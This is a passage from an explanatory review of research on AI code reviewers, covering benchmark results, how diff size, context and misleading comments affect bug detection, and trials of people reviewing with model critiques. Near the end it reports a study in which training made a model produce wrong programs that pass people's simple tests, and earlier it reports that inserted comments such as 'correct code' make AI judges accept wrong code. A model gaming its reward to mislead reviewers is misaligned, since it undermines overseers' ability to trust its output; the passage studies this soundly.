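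The close match for GPT-5 mini may be partly luck, because the tests differ in other ways whose effects could cancel out. CRBugBench lets the agent read and search the whole project, while the four models in CR-Bench-v2 received only the diff, even though that paper's formal definition of the task includes the earlier code. More than half of CRBugBench's public bugs are not visible in the diff alone, so access to the project probably helps a lot. Neither study ran the same reviewer on the same tasks with and without that access. Gemini Code Assist was installed on full copies of the projects and still did poorly, but Google does not disclose which model it uses or how much of the project that model reads.

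The selection of bugs could also affect the results. Pereira and colleagues write that they used Claude Opus 4.5 to remove bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the code change. But the model did this before the researchers had traced each bug to the pull request under review, so it saw only the fix. They asked it only whether the fix corrected a mistake that more careful review might have prevented. Some of the remaining bugs may therefore be impossible to recognise from the diff the reviewer receives.

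Tracing bugs to the wrong pull requests could lower the scores further. If 37% of the pull requests in CR-Bench-v2 were wrongly traced and reviewers found none of those bugs, a score of 33% overall would be about 52% on the correctly traced ones. This is only an illustration. The 37% is the share that Claude Opus 4.8 rejected for CRBugBench, and nobody has published such a check of CR-Bench-v2.

Of the possible explanations for the gap, scoring has the most direct evidence against it. Changing the judge or its instructions moved GPT-5.2's result with Reflexion by about five points, far too little to explain the gap. CR-Bench-v2 is also more lenient than CRBugBench in one respect, because it counts every comment. GPT-5.2 with Reflexion wrote about nine comments per pull request, and a bug identified in the ninth would not count towards CRBugBench's recall within five.

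### Models released since September 2026

Neither benchmark includes a model released since September 2026. CodeRabbit, which sells a code reviewer, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it came out. CodeRabbit's *GPT-6 Astra review* (2026) reports that Astra identified about 4% more known bugs than GPT-5.6 Sol and 22% more than Claude Opus 5, counting only findings a developer could act on. The absolute rates were 61.3% for Astra, 59.0% for Sol and 50.2% for Opus 5, according to Futurum Group's *GPT-6 Astra Sharpens Cross-File Bug Detection at a 2.5× Price*. On harder reviews that involved several files, Astra's lead grew to 20% over Sol and 33% over Opus 5.

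CodeRabbit calls the result early and directional and does not report the number of bugs. The lead over Sol is only 2.3 points overall, so it could be noise.

The older models rank in the reverse of their order on CRBugBench, where Opus 5 beat Sol by about 15 points. In July, CodeRabbit's *Claude Opus 5 review* (2026) had already described Opus 5 as the first model in its line that did not simply find more bugs. In CodeRabbit's harness, the model had become more precise but found fewer bugs. With Copilot, the same model wrote twice as many comments as its competitors. A ranking of models from one harness may not hold in another, so a team choosing a model would do well to test it with the software it will use.

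Vendors' tests warrant some caution. Greptile (2025) used the tracing method to compare its reviewer with four others on 50 bugs, and its reviewer came first or tied for first at every severity level.

### Bugs that nobody has found

Every task in CRBugBench and CR-Bench-v2 contains a known bug, so neither benchmark tests how reviewers handle correct changes. DoorDash's 105 cases include pull requests with almost no real problems, to catch reviewers that flag problems in clean code, but DoorDash does not report separate results for them.

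The known bugs are also not a random sample of all bugs. Somebody had to notice each one and describe it well enough for a model to recognise it, and for the traced bugs, somebody also had to fix the problem by changing existing lines. A reviewer that catches 64% of these bugs may catch a smaller share of those nobody has noticed yet. CRBugBench's pull requests date from 2015 to 2026, so people probably wrote most of the code, and the results may not carry over to code that models write.

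Memorisation is possible here too, because many of the public fixes were online before the newest models were trained. Yang and colleagues deleted each project's later history and restricted internet access, and they found no cheating when they audited the agents' actions. But the restriction was incomplete. On one task from the video downloader yt-dlp, Claude Opus 5 fetched about 25 pages from an internet archive and used them to test the code. That was good reviewing, but an agent that can reach an archive could in principle also look up the fix.

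## How bug type, program length and misleading text affect detection

The best review agent on CRBugBench found 72% of the known bugs, but the chance of finding a bug depends on the bug and the code change around it. Yang and colleagues used their models' reviews to estimate how much features such as diff size and bug severity affect detection.

### The odds of catching a bug in a real pull request

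They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of detection change when one feature changes and the others stay the same. The odds are the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss, so a 70% chance means odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. Each feature multiplies the odds by a number called its odds ratio. The ratio for larger diffs is 0.591, which would lower odds of 2.33 to 1.38, or a 58% chance (1.38 / 2.38).

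The last column of the table applies the same conversion to the other odds ratios.

| Feature | Compared with | Odds ratio | A 70% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger diff | a diff one step smaller | 0.591 | 58% |
| Mixed change, such as code plus tests | a change with one fewer kind of file | 0.795 | 65% |
| Pull request that fixes a bug | one that adds a feature | 0.521 | 55% |
| Usability bug | a bug that gives wrong behaviour | 0.454 | 51% |
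| High or critical severity | medium or low severity | 1.906 | 82% |
| Bug visible in the diff | a bug that needs other evidence | 2.621 | 86% |

A "step" in the first row is one standard deviation of the logarithm of the number of changed lines, so each step multiplies the size of the diff instead of adding a fixed number of lines. If the standard deviation of the natural logarithm were 1.4, for example, one step would multiply the size by about four, and the median diff of 189 lines would grow to about 770. Two steps would lower a 70% chance to 45%. The ratio for mixed changes seems to apply to each additional kind of file.

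Because the ratios multiply, several difficulties together can greatly reduce the chance of detection. For example, a bug that is visible in the diff might have a 70% chance of detection. If it were not visible and the diff were one step larger, the model's estimate would fall to about 34%.

The programming language made no significant difference, and neither did project size once the regression accounted for diff size. A small change to a huge project is therefore not necessarily hard to review, although the agents did worse on the company's private code.

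These are associations, and some may have other causes. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a bug fix concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it breaks. But bug fixes also tend to touch code that someone has already got wrong, and that code may be harder to review. A language model also assigned several of the labels. On a sample of 40, its visibility labels agreed only fairly well with people's (chance-corrected agreement of 0.68), while its two-way severity labels agreed better (0.90).

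The severity result could partly reflect what agents report rather than what they detect, since Copilot's standard prompt discourages minor findings. An agent may detect a confusing error message but leave it out of its review.

Newer models have not improved evenly across these categories. Claude Opus 5's lead over the other models was largest on new features and bug fixes and much smaller on refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it should do. Some newer models also missed bugs that an older model had caught. These misses came to 8.9% for some pairs of models but at most 1.2% when the newer model was Opus 5.

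### Severity and category on the second benchmark

On CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues also found that the stronger models caught severe bugs more often. The table shows the share of known bugs that each model found after rechecking its own review.

| Severity | Number of bugs | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 mini | Gemma 4 31B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 56 | 45.8% | 48.8% | 23.8% | 16.1% |
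| Medium | 105 | 27.0% | 26.0% | 20.3% | 12.7% |
| Low | 13 | 25.6% | 30.8% | 23.1% | 7.7% |

For GPT-5.2, the gap between high and medium severity corresponds to an odds ratio of about 2.3, close to CRBugBench's 1.9. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because only CRBugBench's is adjusted for other features. But the effect has the same direction in two benchmarks with different bugs and different reviewers, so the link between severity and detection is one of the better-supported findings about bug type.

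One explanation is that severity, as CR-Bench-v2 defines it, partly measures how unusual an input has to be to trigger the bug. A high-severity bug breaks core functions in common situations, while "low" includes edge cases. A reviewer who imagines ordinary inputs will run into the high-severity bugs but may never think of the edge cases.

The benchmarks' results agree less clearly on usability bugs. In CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5.2 found 25.6% of the usability bugs and 29.5% of the bugs that caused wrong or missing behaviour. Only 13 bugs were usability bugs, and 12 of those were also low-severity, so the effects of bug type and severity cannot be separated in that benchmark. In CRBugBench's regression, which includes both features, usability bugs are still harder to detect.

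Of the 174 bugs in CR-Bench-v2, 144 are structural, meaning faults in a program's logic or the order of its steps. GPT-5.2 found 35.9% of these and 29.8% of the 19 bugs in how components fit together, while GPT-5 mini found 34.3% and 36.8%, respectively. GPT-5.2 missed all seven bugs that came from missing or misunderstood requirements. A reviewer that sees only a diff might be expected to miss such bugs, but seven are too few to establish that it does.

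The second look itself seemed to help most with compatibility bugs, where GPT-5.2's detection rate rose from 12.8% to 43.6%, or about four more bugs out of 13. This is the largest gain for any group of more than ten bugs.

### Longer programs

A reviewer may have to read a longer program, a longer diff, or more supporting material alongside the same diff. These are separate difficulties, so results for one may be weak evidence about the others.

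The cleanest way to test the effect of program length is to put the same kind of bug into increasingly long programs. *Bug In the Code Stack* (Lee, Sharma and Hu, 2024) did this by stacking unrelated Python samples to a chosen length, then adding one syntax error, such as a missing colon. The model had to give the line number and the type of error. Measured in tokens, the longest programs were about 40 times as long as a typical CriticGPT training answer.

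| Model | 500 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 84% | 74% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84% | 72% | 46% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 50% | 18% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 29% | 6% |

Three of these models started at almost the same level and ended far apart, so a test on short functions would have hidden the difference. (Lee and colleagues describe 25 trials for each model and length. That number could not produce GPT-4o's 91% at 1,000 tokens, so the precision of these figures is unclear.)

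Detection also depended on the type of error. GPT-4o found 93% of the missing colons but only 18% of the missing quotation marks. It may have noticed some of the missing quotation marks but mislabeled them, because "mismatched quotation" was a separate answer and the two are easy to confuse.

All of these models are now old. The task was also artificial, because Python reports syntax errors before a program starts and the stacked samples were unrelated. The test measures how well a model searches a long text, which is only part of reviewing.

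In *Large Language Models for In-File Vulnerability Localization*, Sovrano, Bauer and Bacchelli (2025) used real vulnerabilities instead. They collected more than 750 files, each with a known vulnerability of one of three kinds: cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a web page to run their code; SQL injection, where text a user types becomes part of a database command; and path traversal, the fault in the earlier `/safedir` example. They asked models including GPT-4 and GPT-4o to point out the vulnerable lines.

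The original files differed in more than length and the position of the vulnerable lines. To isolate those two factors, the researchers ran a second experiment in which they moved the same vulnerable lines to different places in files of different sizes. For all three kinds of vulnerability, the models did significantly worse when the lines were near the end of a large file.

Cutting the files into smaller pieces raised recall by more than 37% on average. However, a vulnerability can depend on two distant functions, and a cut between them hides the connection. False alarms could also rise, because each extra piece is another request to look for dangerous lines.

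An experiment with newer models suggests that length still affects detection when agents can run code. In *WitnessGym* (2026), an agent must prove that a bug exists by writing a test that exposes it. The experiment used 400 cases of a single kind of bug, a reversed condition, with four lengths of execution context (the code involved in reaching the bug). An agent using GPT-5.4 succeeded in 80% of the cases with short contexts and 52% of those with long ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate fell by 36 percentage points, and every other agent also did worse with long contexts.

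Each length had 100 cases, so chance is unlikely to explain the 28-point drop. But proving a bug is harder than reporting one. An agent might recognise the reversed condition in a long program and still fail to set up the objects and files the test needs.

By contrast, *SoK* (2025), a study of security problems in AI coding tools, found that models detected vulnerabilities more often in longer functions, in all the programming languages tested. The functions varied naturally in length, so the longer ones may also have contained more obvious kinds of vulnerability or more clues to the code's purpose. Even a long function is short compared with the files that Sovrano and colleagues used.

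The studies disagree even more about how a bug's position affects detection. Lee and colleagues found that many models did worst in the middle of the code, Sovrano and colleagues found weaker detection at the end, and *SoK* found no significant effect. A team therefore has little reason to expect that moving code within a file would help a reviewer.

### Longer diffs

The odds ratio of 0.591 is for the number of changed lines, not the length of the file around them. A one-line change to a 5,000-line file is a small diff, while a new 800-line module is a large one in which any line could be wrong.

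Yang and colleagues think a larger diff leaves the reviewer less attention for each part. A larger diff may also contain more real bugs, but the benchmark counts only one. Most of the models wrote two or three comments per review, so a model could use all of its comments on other real bugs and get no credit.

The researchers advise teams to split unrelated changes into separate pull requests and to use stronger models and careful human review for large pull requests. Splitting mixed changes is sensible, although the regression can't show that it would improve the review of a given pull request. If the parts depend on each other, splitting them could even hide a bug in how they interact.

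### More context beside the same diff

Experiments that give the reviewer more of the surrounding code in advance have had mixed results, though the extra code ought to help with bugs that are not visible in the diff alone.

*SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) compared three versions of the prompt on 100 pull requests and scored the reviews against human reviewers' comments.

1. The shortest version has the diff, a summary of the main changes and some basic details, in about 2,000 tokens.
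2. The middle version adds related code and a description of how settings reach the code that uses them, for about 2,200 tokens.
3. The longest version also adds outlines of the tests, for about 2,500 tokens.

All eight models scored lower with the longest version than with the shortest. Here are five of them.

| Model | Diff and summary | With related code | With test outlines too |
|---|---|---|---|
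| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.110 | 0.095 | 0.093 |

Each score combines recall with precision and several smaller measures, then subtracts penalties for invented problems and repetition, so a lower score can mean more false claims instead of fewer detected bugs. A perfect review would get 0.95. With the shortest version, the models detected 21% to 31% of the issues people had raised. Both Mistral models improved slightly when the test outlines were added, although Kumar describes the decline as steady from version to version.

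The most surprising drop was on issues that depend on unchanged code in the same file, which related code should help most to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on these issues fell from 0.22 to 0.10 when the prompt included related code. Kumar concludes that the models had trouble focusing on the changed lines when the prompt also contained other code.

A simpler possibility is that the extra material pushed out part of the change under review on large pull requests. Kumar's design aims to give about 40% of the prompt to the diff and half to related code and tests. That leaves about 1,000 tokens for the diff in a 2,500-token prompt, while the shortest version can give it most of its 2,000 tokens. A test that kept the whole diff in every prompt would settle whether that explains the result.

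Two security studies found that extra context doesn't reliably help. One of them, *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026), compared prompts containing only the function in question with prompts that added code from related functions. Three of the 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, all favouring less context. The added code hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5's results but changed GPT-4.1 mini's a great deal.

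In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026), the effect of context depended on the model and the kind of context. One kind raised GPT-5.5's true security findings from 80 to 91 but left those of Composer-2.5, another coding model, almost unchanged. A second kind made no difference for GPT-5.5 but raised Composer-2.5's true findings from 72.5 to 87. A team that tested only one model could easily draw the wrong conclusion about either kind.

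These experiments don't imply that a reviewer does better without access to the project. A review agent can look up functions as needed, whereas a fixed prompt includes only what its designer expected to be relevant. To catch a bug that involves code elsewhere in the project, the agent has to find that code.

### Where a review goes wrong

Yang and colleagues tracked six frontier models through their reviews to see at which stage they missed the bug. The agent opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and named the bug in 56.2%.

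More than half of the failures therefore happened after the agent had commented on the right file. Claude Opus 5 did better at both later stages, commenting on the faulty file in 91.9% of its runs and naming the bug in 75%, but it too sometimes commented on the right file and missed the bug.

The researchers conclude that agents can find the relevant code but fail to diagnose the bug. The first figure is weak support for this, because the diff lists every file the pull request changed and the fault is normally in one of them, so an agent hardly needs to search. The agent may also need a different file, such as one that calls the changed function, and these percentages don't show how often it opened that file. Some of the failures at "diagnosis" may therefore be failures to fetch the necessary evidence. Yang and colleagues' reading of individual cases suggests this, since catching many of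 the missed bugs required knowledge of the wider project or of an outside library.

Agents could also get evidence by running the code, but they seldom did. They spent about 75% of their turns reading and searching, and only 8% running anything. Claude Opus 5 ran code in 9.7% of its turns and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.9%. Half of Opus 5's runs lasted past turn 35, compared with turn 17 for Sol. At those rates, a typical Opus 5 review would run code about three times and a typical Sol review about once.

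In one review of the Windows program GitExtensions, Opus 5 installed the necessary development tools and built a small test project, which proved that a file the program needs was missing from the finished package. Other models missed the bug, which would have been hard to confirm just by reading the code. Cases like this suggest that agents should run code more often, but Yang and colleagues did not test that directly. Opus 5 may also have done better because its reviews were longer or because it is a stronger model.

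### Comments and descriptions that state the intention

Some agents had all the information they needed to catch a bug but believed the misleading part of it. In a task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, the pull request contained a faulty condition. A code comment and the pull request description both stated what the condition was supposed to do. The condition didn't do that, but every model endorsed it.

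This made-up function has the same kind of fault:

```python
def should_retry(status, attempts):
    # Retry only if the server is busy and attempts remain.
    return status == 503 or attempts < 3    # correct: and
```

The function correctly returns true on a first attempt with status 503, which means the server is temporarily unavailable. But it also returns true on a first attempt with status 404, which means the page doesn't exist, and it never stops retrying while the server stays unavailable. Someone who has just read the comment expects "and", so they can easily miss the "or".

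GPT-4 made a similar mistake with the bracket-matching function described earlier, when it worked out what a correct program would return. It had to guess that function's purpose, but in the Selenium case the author had written the purpose down, which made the mistake even easier to make.

Existing code can mislead a reviewer in the same way. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and checked other parts of the file against it. Yang and colleagues found these cases by reading 20 tasks on which the agents' results had differed. The cases show that current models can be misled this way, but 20 selected tasks can't show how often.

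In an earlier paper, *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) measured how such text affects judges. They took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution to each. They removed all the original comments, then changed the solutions in ways that don't affect what the programs do. The judges reasoned step by step before giving a verdict. These are the results for Python.

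| Change to the program | GPT-4o: wrong programs accepted | GPT-4o: correct programs rejected | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: wrong programs accepted | Claude 3.5 Sonnet: correct programs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 15% | 19% | 36% |
| Comment reading "correct code" | 49% | 8% | 35% | 17% |
| Comment implying an expert author | 39% | 15% | 19% | 37% |
| Random variable names | 45% | 13% | 31% | 27% |
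| Comments describing a different task | 18% | 40% | 15% | 51% |

A two-word comment at the top of the file nearly doubled the share of wrong programs that Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted. It also halved the share of correct programs that the model rejected, so overall accuracy on this even mix of correct and wrong programs rose slightly, from 72% to 74%. The comment mainly made the judge more lenient. Despite the higher accuracy, a merge gate using this judge would let through more wrong code when the comment was present.

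Claims about the author had less effect. A comment implying that an expert wrote the program made little difference to either judge in Python, while one implying that a beginner wrote it lowered GPT-4o's false acceptances from 37% to 29%.

Moon and colleagues found that random variable names made judges more likely to approve a program. Even two-letter names had this effect, and longer ones like `zhVMfD` had a stronger effect. This is odd, because one might expect such names to make approval less likely. Moon and colleagues suggest that judges may treat strange names as a sign of sophistication. Meaningless names may also remove clues to the bug. If a variable called `total` holds an average, the mismatch is visible, but a random name would hide it.

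None of these changes quite reproduces the Selenium case, in which the comment correctly described the requirement but the code failed to meet it. The false descriptions in this experiment referred to a different task altogether, and they mostly made judges reject programs, including correct ones. A closer test would add accurate descriptions of the intended behavior to incorrect programs. Somebody could write such comments deliberately to get bad code approved, but ordinarily they would come from programmers who had made honest mistakes.

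Moon and colleagues also asked the judges to write test cases before deciding, but the superficial changes still affected their judgments. The test reports in Yu and colleagues' experiment also hardly helped, probably because nobody ran the tests. For `should_retry`, a judge that relies on the comment would predict "false" for a first attempt with status 404 and count the test as passed. The function actually returns "true" for that input, so running the test would expose the bug.

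## People reviewing with a critic compared with people alone

A person who reads a model's comments before acting on them can discard those that describe hallucinated bugs and add comments about bugs the model missed. In OpenAI's trial of CriticGPT, contractors often discarded comments but rarely added any.

### Editing CriticGPT's draft

McAleese and colleagues pre-filled some contractors' responses with CriticGPT's critique. These contractors could keep, reword or delete its comments and add their own. Other contractors then rated the finished critiques, again without knowing their source.

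Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft wrote substantially more comprehensive critiques than contractors who worked alone. Their critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer hallucinated bugs and nitpicks.

The contractors' edits help explain this. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded comments or added new ones. Deleting a comment can remove a false claim, but the contractors had to add a comment to report a bug that the draft missed.

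On natural bugs, the teams' critiques also contained fewer spurious comments than CriticGPT critiques of similar comprehensiveness. The contractors therefore did more than shorten the draft, and seem to have had some skill at picking out the bad comments.

Adding a human editor to CriticGPT did not make its critiques noticeably more popular. On natural bugs, raters preferred the team's critiques to those of people alone 60.4% of the time. For CriticGPT without an editor, the figure was 62.8%, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

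### Choosing the correct program

More comprehensive comments don't necessarily lead to better decisions about which code is correct. McAleese and colleagues tested this on programming-contest problems, where tests can show which solutions are correct. Contractors saw two solutions to a problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. Some also saw a model's critique of each solution.

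The critiques did not significantly help the contractors. Contractors made more mistakes as the problems got harder, so there was room for improvement. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computation for the task. They had sampled many solutions from ChatGPT to find pairs hard to tell apart, but gave contractors only one critique of each solution. The critic was also an early version without the search. A stronger critic might well help, but the main trial measured only the quality of the critiques. This result is a reason not to assume that better critiques lead people to better verdicts.

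### A second look at "flawless" answers

OpenAI also tested the critic on answers that people had already reviewed. The researchers ran CriticGPT, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided that CriticGPT had found a problem serious enough to lower the answer's rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a "flawless" answer a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

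The 24% figure covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% figure comes from "flawless" answers that no critic had selected. The two figures therefore don't show that a critique makes people four times as likely to notice a problem.

Suppose CriticGPT reported problems in 25 of every 100 answers, including all 6 that a second contractor would have marked down anyway. Contractors would then mark down 24% of the flagged answers, compared with 6% of all answers, even if reading the critiques did not help them. The real selection was probably less perfect, but McAleese and colleagues do not report how many answers the critic flagged. A fairer comparison would have had other contractors rate the same flagged answers without the critiques.

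Some contractors may also have believed a hallucinated problem, which would make the 24% too high. Most of the answers were not code, so the audit is only indirect evidence about code review.

Even if selection explains the whole difference, knowing which answers deserve a second look would still be useful. The researchers improved the selection further by starting with the critiques that their reward model scored highest. Contractors then found more real problems and fewer hallucinated ones.

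### An experiment with professional developers

Yang and colleagues cite a less encouraging experiment to caution against trusting model reviews too much. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers review small programs with and without a model's help. All but one were professional developers at the time, and they had a median of ten years' programming experience.

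The researchers used six programs, including a stopwatch and a to-do list, each written in both Java and Python. The twelve versions ranged from 75 to 528 lines, and the researchers planted 48 issues in them. About 70% of the issues, such as duplicated code, made the code harder to maintain or less efficient without changing its results. The rest were functional defects.

Each developer reviewed up to three programs, under different conditions. In one, they worked alone. In another, they started with a review by ChatGPT Plus (then using GPT-4) and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the third, they started with a "perfect" review that listed exactly the planted issues. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but told the developers it was automatic. The table gives averages over 24 reviews per condition, except where noted.

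| | No model review | GPT-4's review | Staged perfect review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the review provided | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Provided issues that the developer kept | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues in the final review | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | usually 100% |
| Time for the whole review | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
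| Confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's review, developers reported about four more issues per program but did not find more of the planted ones. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of the planted issues on average, so the developers had added very few. (The researchers also report that developers kept 89% of GPT-4's issues. The averages in the table imply 81%, so the higher figure is probably an average of each review's own percentage.)

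The additional issues were mostly minor. Two developers from outside the experiment rated severity from 1 to 3, giving the planted issues an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. One of GPT-4's comments was that a method's logic was sound but might benefit from explanatory comments. But GPT-4 missed a planted bug in a program that converts numbers to hexadecimal. The program used base 8 instead of base 16, so it turned 10 into "12" instead of "A". It still gave the right answer for every number from 0 to 7.

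Tufano and colleagues conclude that model reviews raise the number of low-severity issues found but not high-severity ones. "High-severity" means the planted issues, most of which were not functional bugs, and the two raters' agreement on severity was weak (0.315, where 1 is perfect). The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about dangerous bugs than the conclusion suggests.

Neither kind of model review saved time. Developers had to read each comment and check it against the code, even when every comment was correct. The longer average times in the table and the small differences in confidence could both be due to chance. The researchers suggest that confidence depends mainly on understanding the program, and that a list of problems adds little to that understanding.

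### Looking where the model looked

Developers who started from a model's review mostly commented on the lines it had marked. The 24 reviews that people wrote alone covered 484 different lines of code in total, compared with 371 for those that started from GPT-4's review. On the Java version of the number converter, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the other two had marked, while three who started from GPT-4's review raised three such issues.

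This matters most on projects that ask two or more people to review each change. A second reviewer helps largely by looking in different places from the first. If both start from the same model review, they are more likely to miss the same bugs. McAleese and colleagues raise a similar concern about training data, where a critic could remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that people finish their own review before they see the model's. That seems sensible, but their experiment did not test it. They also cite an earlier experiment by Spadini and colleagues, in which 85 participants reviewed code with or without existing review comments. The comments helped people find particular types of bug they would otherwise have overlooked. Seeing somebody else's comments first can therefore draw attention to a kind of problem as well as a place in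 the code.

### Why the two trials disagree

The simplest explanation for the different results is that the drafts differed in quality. CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than OpenAI's contractors did, so a contractor who kept most of its comments would produce a better critique than one working alone. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues, while the developers found about half by themselves, so keeping its comments could not raise their score much. When the developers were given a perfect draft, their final reviews were nearly perfect.

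In all three cases, the final review was about as thorough as the draft. On this reading, the results of the two trials are largely consistent. People edit a model's review but seldom extend it, so the final review depends heavily on the model's draft.

Several other differences between the trials could have contributed.

| | CriticGPT trial | Developer experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | trained to find bugs, with a search for longer critiques | ordinary ChatGPT Plus, with a one-sentence request |
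| People | contractors, median five years of Python | developers, median ten years of programming |
| Code | typically a few dozen lines | 75 to 528 lines |
| Faults | planted and natural bugs | planted issues, mostly about maintainability |
| Main measure | other contractors' ratings of comprehensiveness | share of planted issues found |

The difference in measures favours CriticGPT's trial. A rater looking for omissions may give credit for several sound comments, while a count of planted issues includes only those issues. ChatGPT without special training also outperformed OpenAI's contractors, so the training alone can't explain why a model's draft helped in one trial and not in the other. Differences in the people taking part and the kinds of fault probably mattered as well.

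The developer experiment is also small. Tufano and colleagues' regression, which adjusts for experience, program and type of issue, estimates that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a planted issue. But the 95% interval, calculated from their standard error, ranges from about halving the odds to about doubling them. If people alone find an issue 50% of the time, people with the review might find it anywhere from 33% to 66% of the time. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

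A later experiment on debugging, a related task, also found no benefit. In *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025), programmers without a language model solved more tasks correctly and fewer incorrectly than those with one. The researchers consider the data too coarse to show that the model caused the difference.

Both review trials used models from the GPT-4 generation, so they can't confirm whether a draft review from a current review agent would help people more than GPT-4's did. It should if people mostly keep what a model gives them, since the draft would identify more of the bugs.

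### Pooling the catches of people and agents

Yang and colleagues compared people with much newer models on CRBugBench. People caught 50% of the bugs, Claude Opus 5 caught 71.9% within its first five comments, and at least one of the two caught 82.1%. The researchers present the last figure as an opportunity for people and agents to collaborate, but they did not test collaboration.

The 50% follows from the benchmark's even split between bugs found before the merge, which people caught by definition, and bugs found after it, which they missed.

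The combined figure follows from the same split. People contribute all the bugs in their half, and Claude Opus 5 adds the 64.2% that it identified in the other half:

50% + (0.642 × 50%) = 82.1%.

A different mix of bugs would change all three figures, even if the people and the agent were as good as before. The 30% and 80% rows below are hypothetical and assume that Opus 5's detection rate for each kind of bug stays the same.

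| Bugs that people caught before the merge | Caught by Claude Opus 5 | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | 75% |
| 50% (CRBugBench) | 72% | 82% |
| 80% | 77% | 93% |

On a project whose reviewers catch 80% of the bugs, people would do slightly better than the agent. The benchmark therefore can't establish that agents review better than people. Yang and colleagues report that they found the two kinds of bug about equally often while building the benchmark (49.7% and 50.3%), so an even split may be realistic for these projects. They acknowledge that the balance would differ on projects with more or less thorough reviews.

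Opus 5 identified 64.2% of the bugs that people had missed, which is good evidence that an agent can add to human review. It also missed about a fifth of the bugs that people had caught, so dropping the human reviewers would have let those through.

People and agents also seemed to catch different kinds of bug. In a regression that included both, people did better than agents on maintainability problems (odds ratio 2.7) but worse on severe bugs (0.45) and reliability bugs (0.59). The researchers suggest that people are better at keeping a project maintainable, while agents check more tirelessly for subtle but critical faults.

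The way the regression labels bugs could also explain this result. It counts a bug as caught by people if it came from a review comment, and as missed if it came from a later bug report. Users report crashes and lost data, but they rarely see that code is hard to maintain. Maintainability problems would therefore enter the benchmark mainly through review comments, and severe bugs would be over-represented among the later reports. People would appear to be good at catching maintainability problems and bad at catching severe bugs even if they caught both equally often.

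The combined figure of 82.1% also depends on people finding the same bugs with an agent's review in front of them as without it, and acting on every correct comment. The developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment did not do this. They found about half of the planted issues alone, and GPT-4 found 42%. If the two had missed issues independently, pooling their separate reviews would have caught about 71%. Developers who started from GPT-4's review caught 50%. Pooling would probably have caught less than 71%, because some issues are hard for both people and models, but the gap between 71% and 50% is large.

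*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (2026) supplements these experiments with an analysis of 1.02 million pull requests from 207 open-source projects. It finds that how people and models work together helps explain the quality of the review. The projects chose how to work, though, so we can't tell from this analysis whether a particular arrangement caused better reviews.

### Wrong programs that pass people's own checks

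How accurately people review alone depends on the mistakes the program's author tends to make, so it is not a fixed baseline. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that training could make a model's wrong programs harder for people to recognise.

Ten students with Python experience had up to ten minutes to judge each program, and could run the code and write their own tests. On problems that the model got wrong both before and after the training, the students accepted 29.6% of the programs it wrote before the training and 47.9% of those it wrote after. The training had barely changed how often the model solved a problem correctly.

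In the programming part of the study, the researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model on people's approval, so they used an automatic substitute. Because people in a pilot usually wrote two or three simple tests for each program, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. This reward correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the students' verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

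A wrong program can easily pass such tests. For example, a program that labels 2 and all larger odd numbers as prime gives the right answer for every number from 2 to 8, but wrongly labels 9 as prime.

Wrong programs written after the training could pass all three to five tests that a student wrote, while those written before it typically failed the first test. The later ones were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated logic, so the students had to rely more on their tests. In one example, the later program was more convincing even though it passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3% for the earlier one. The students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the change.

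The choice of reward seems to have caused the problem. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for passing all the tests, it solved more problems, and its wrong programs misled people far less often.

This small study used a model with 7 billion parameters and did not involve a critic. The increase in the students' error rate was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049). Still, training a critic on people's ratings could similarly favor comments that sound right. OpenAI's use of planted bugs offers some protection against this.

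### When the model finds nothing

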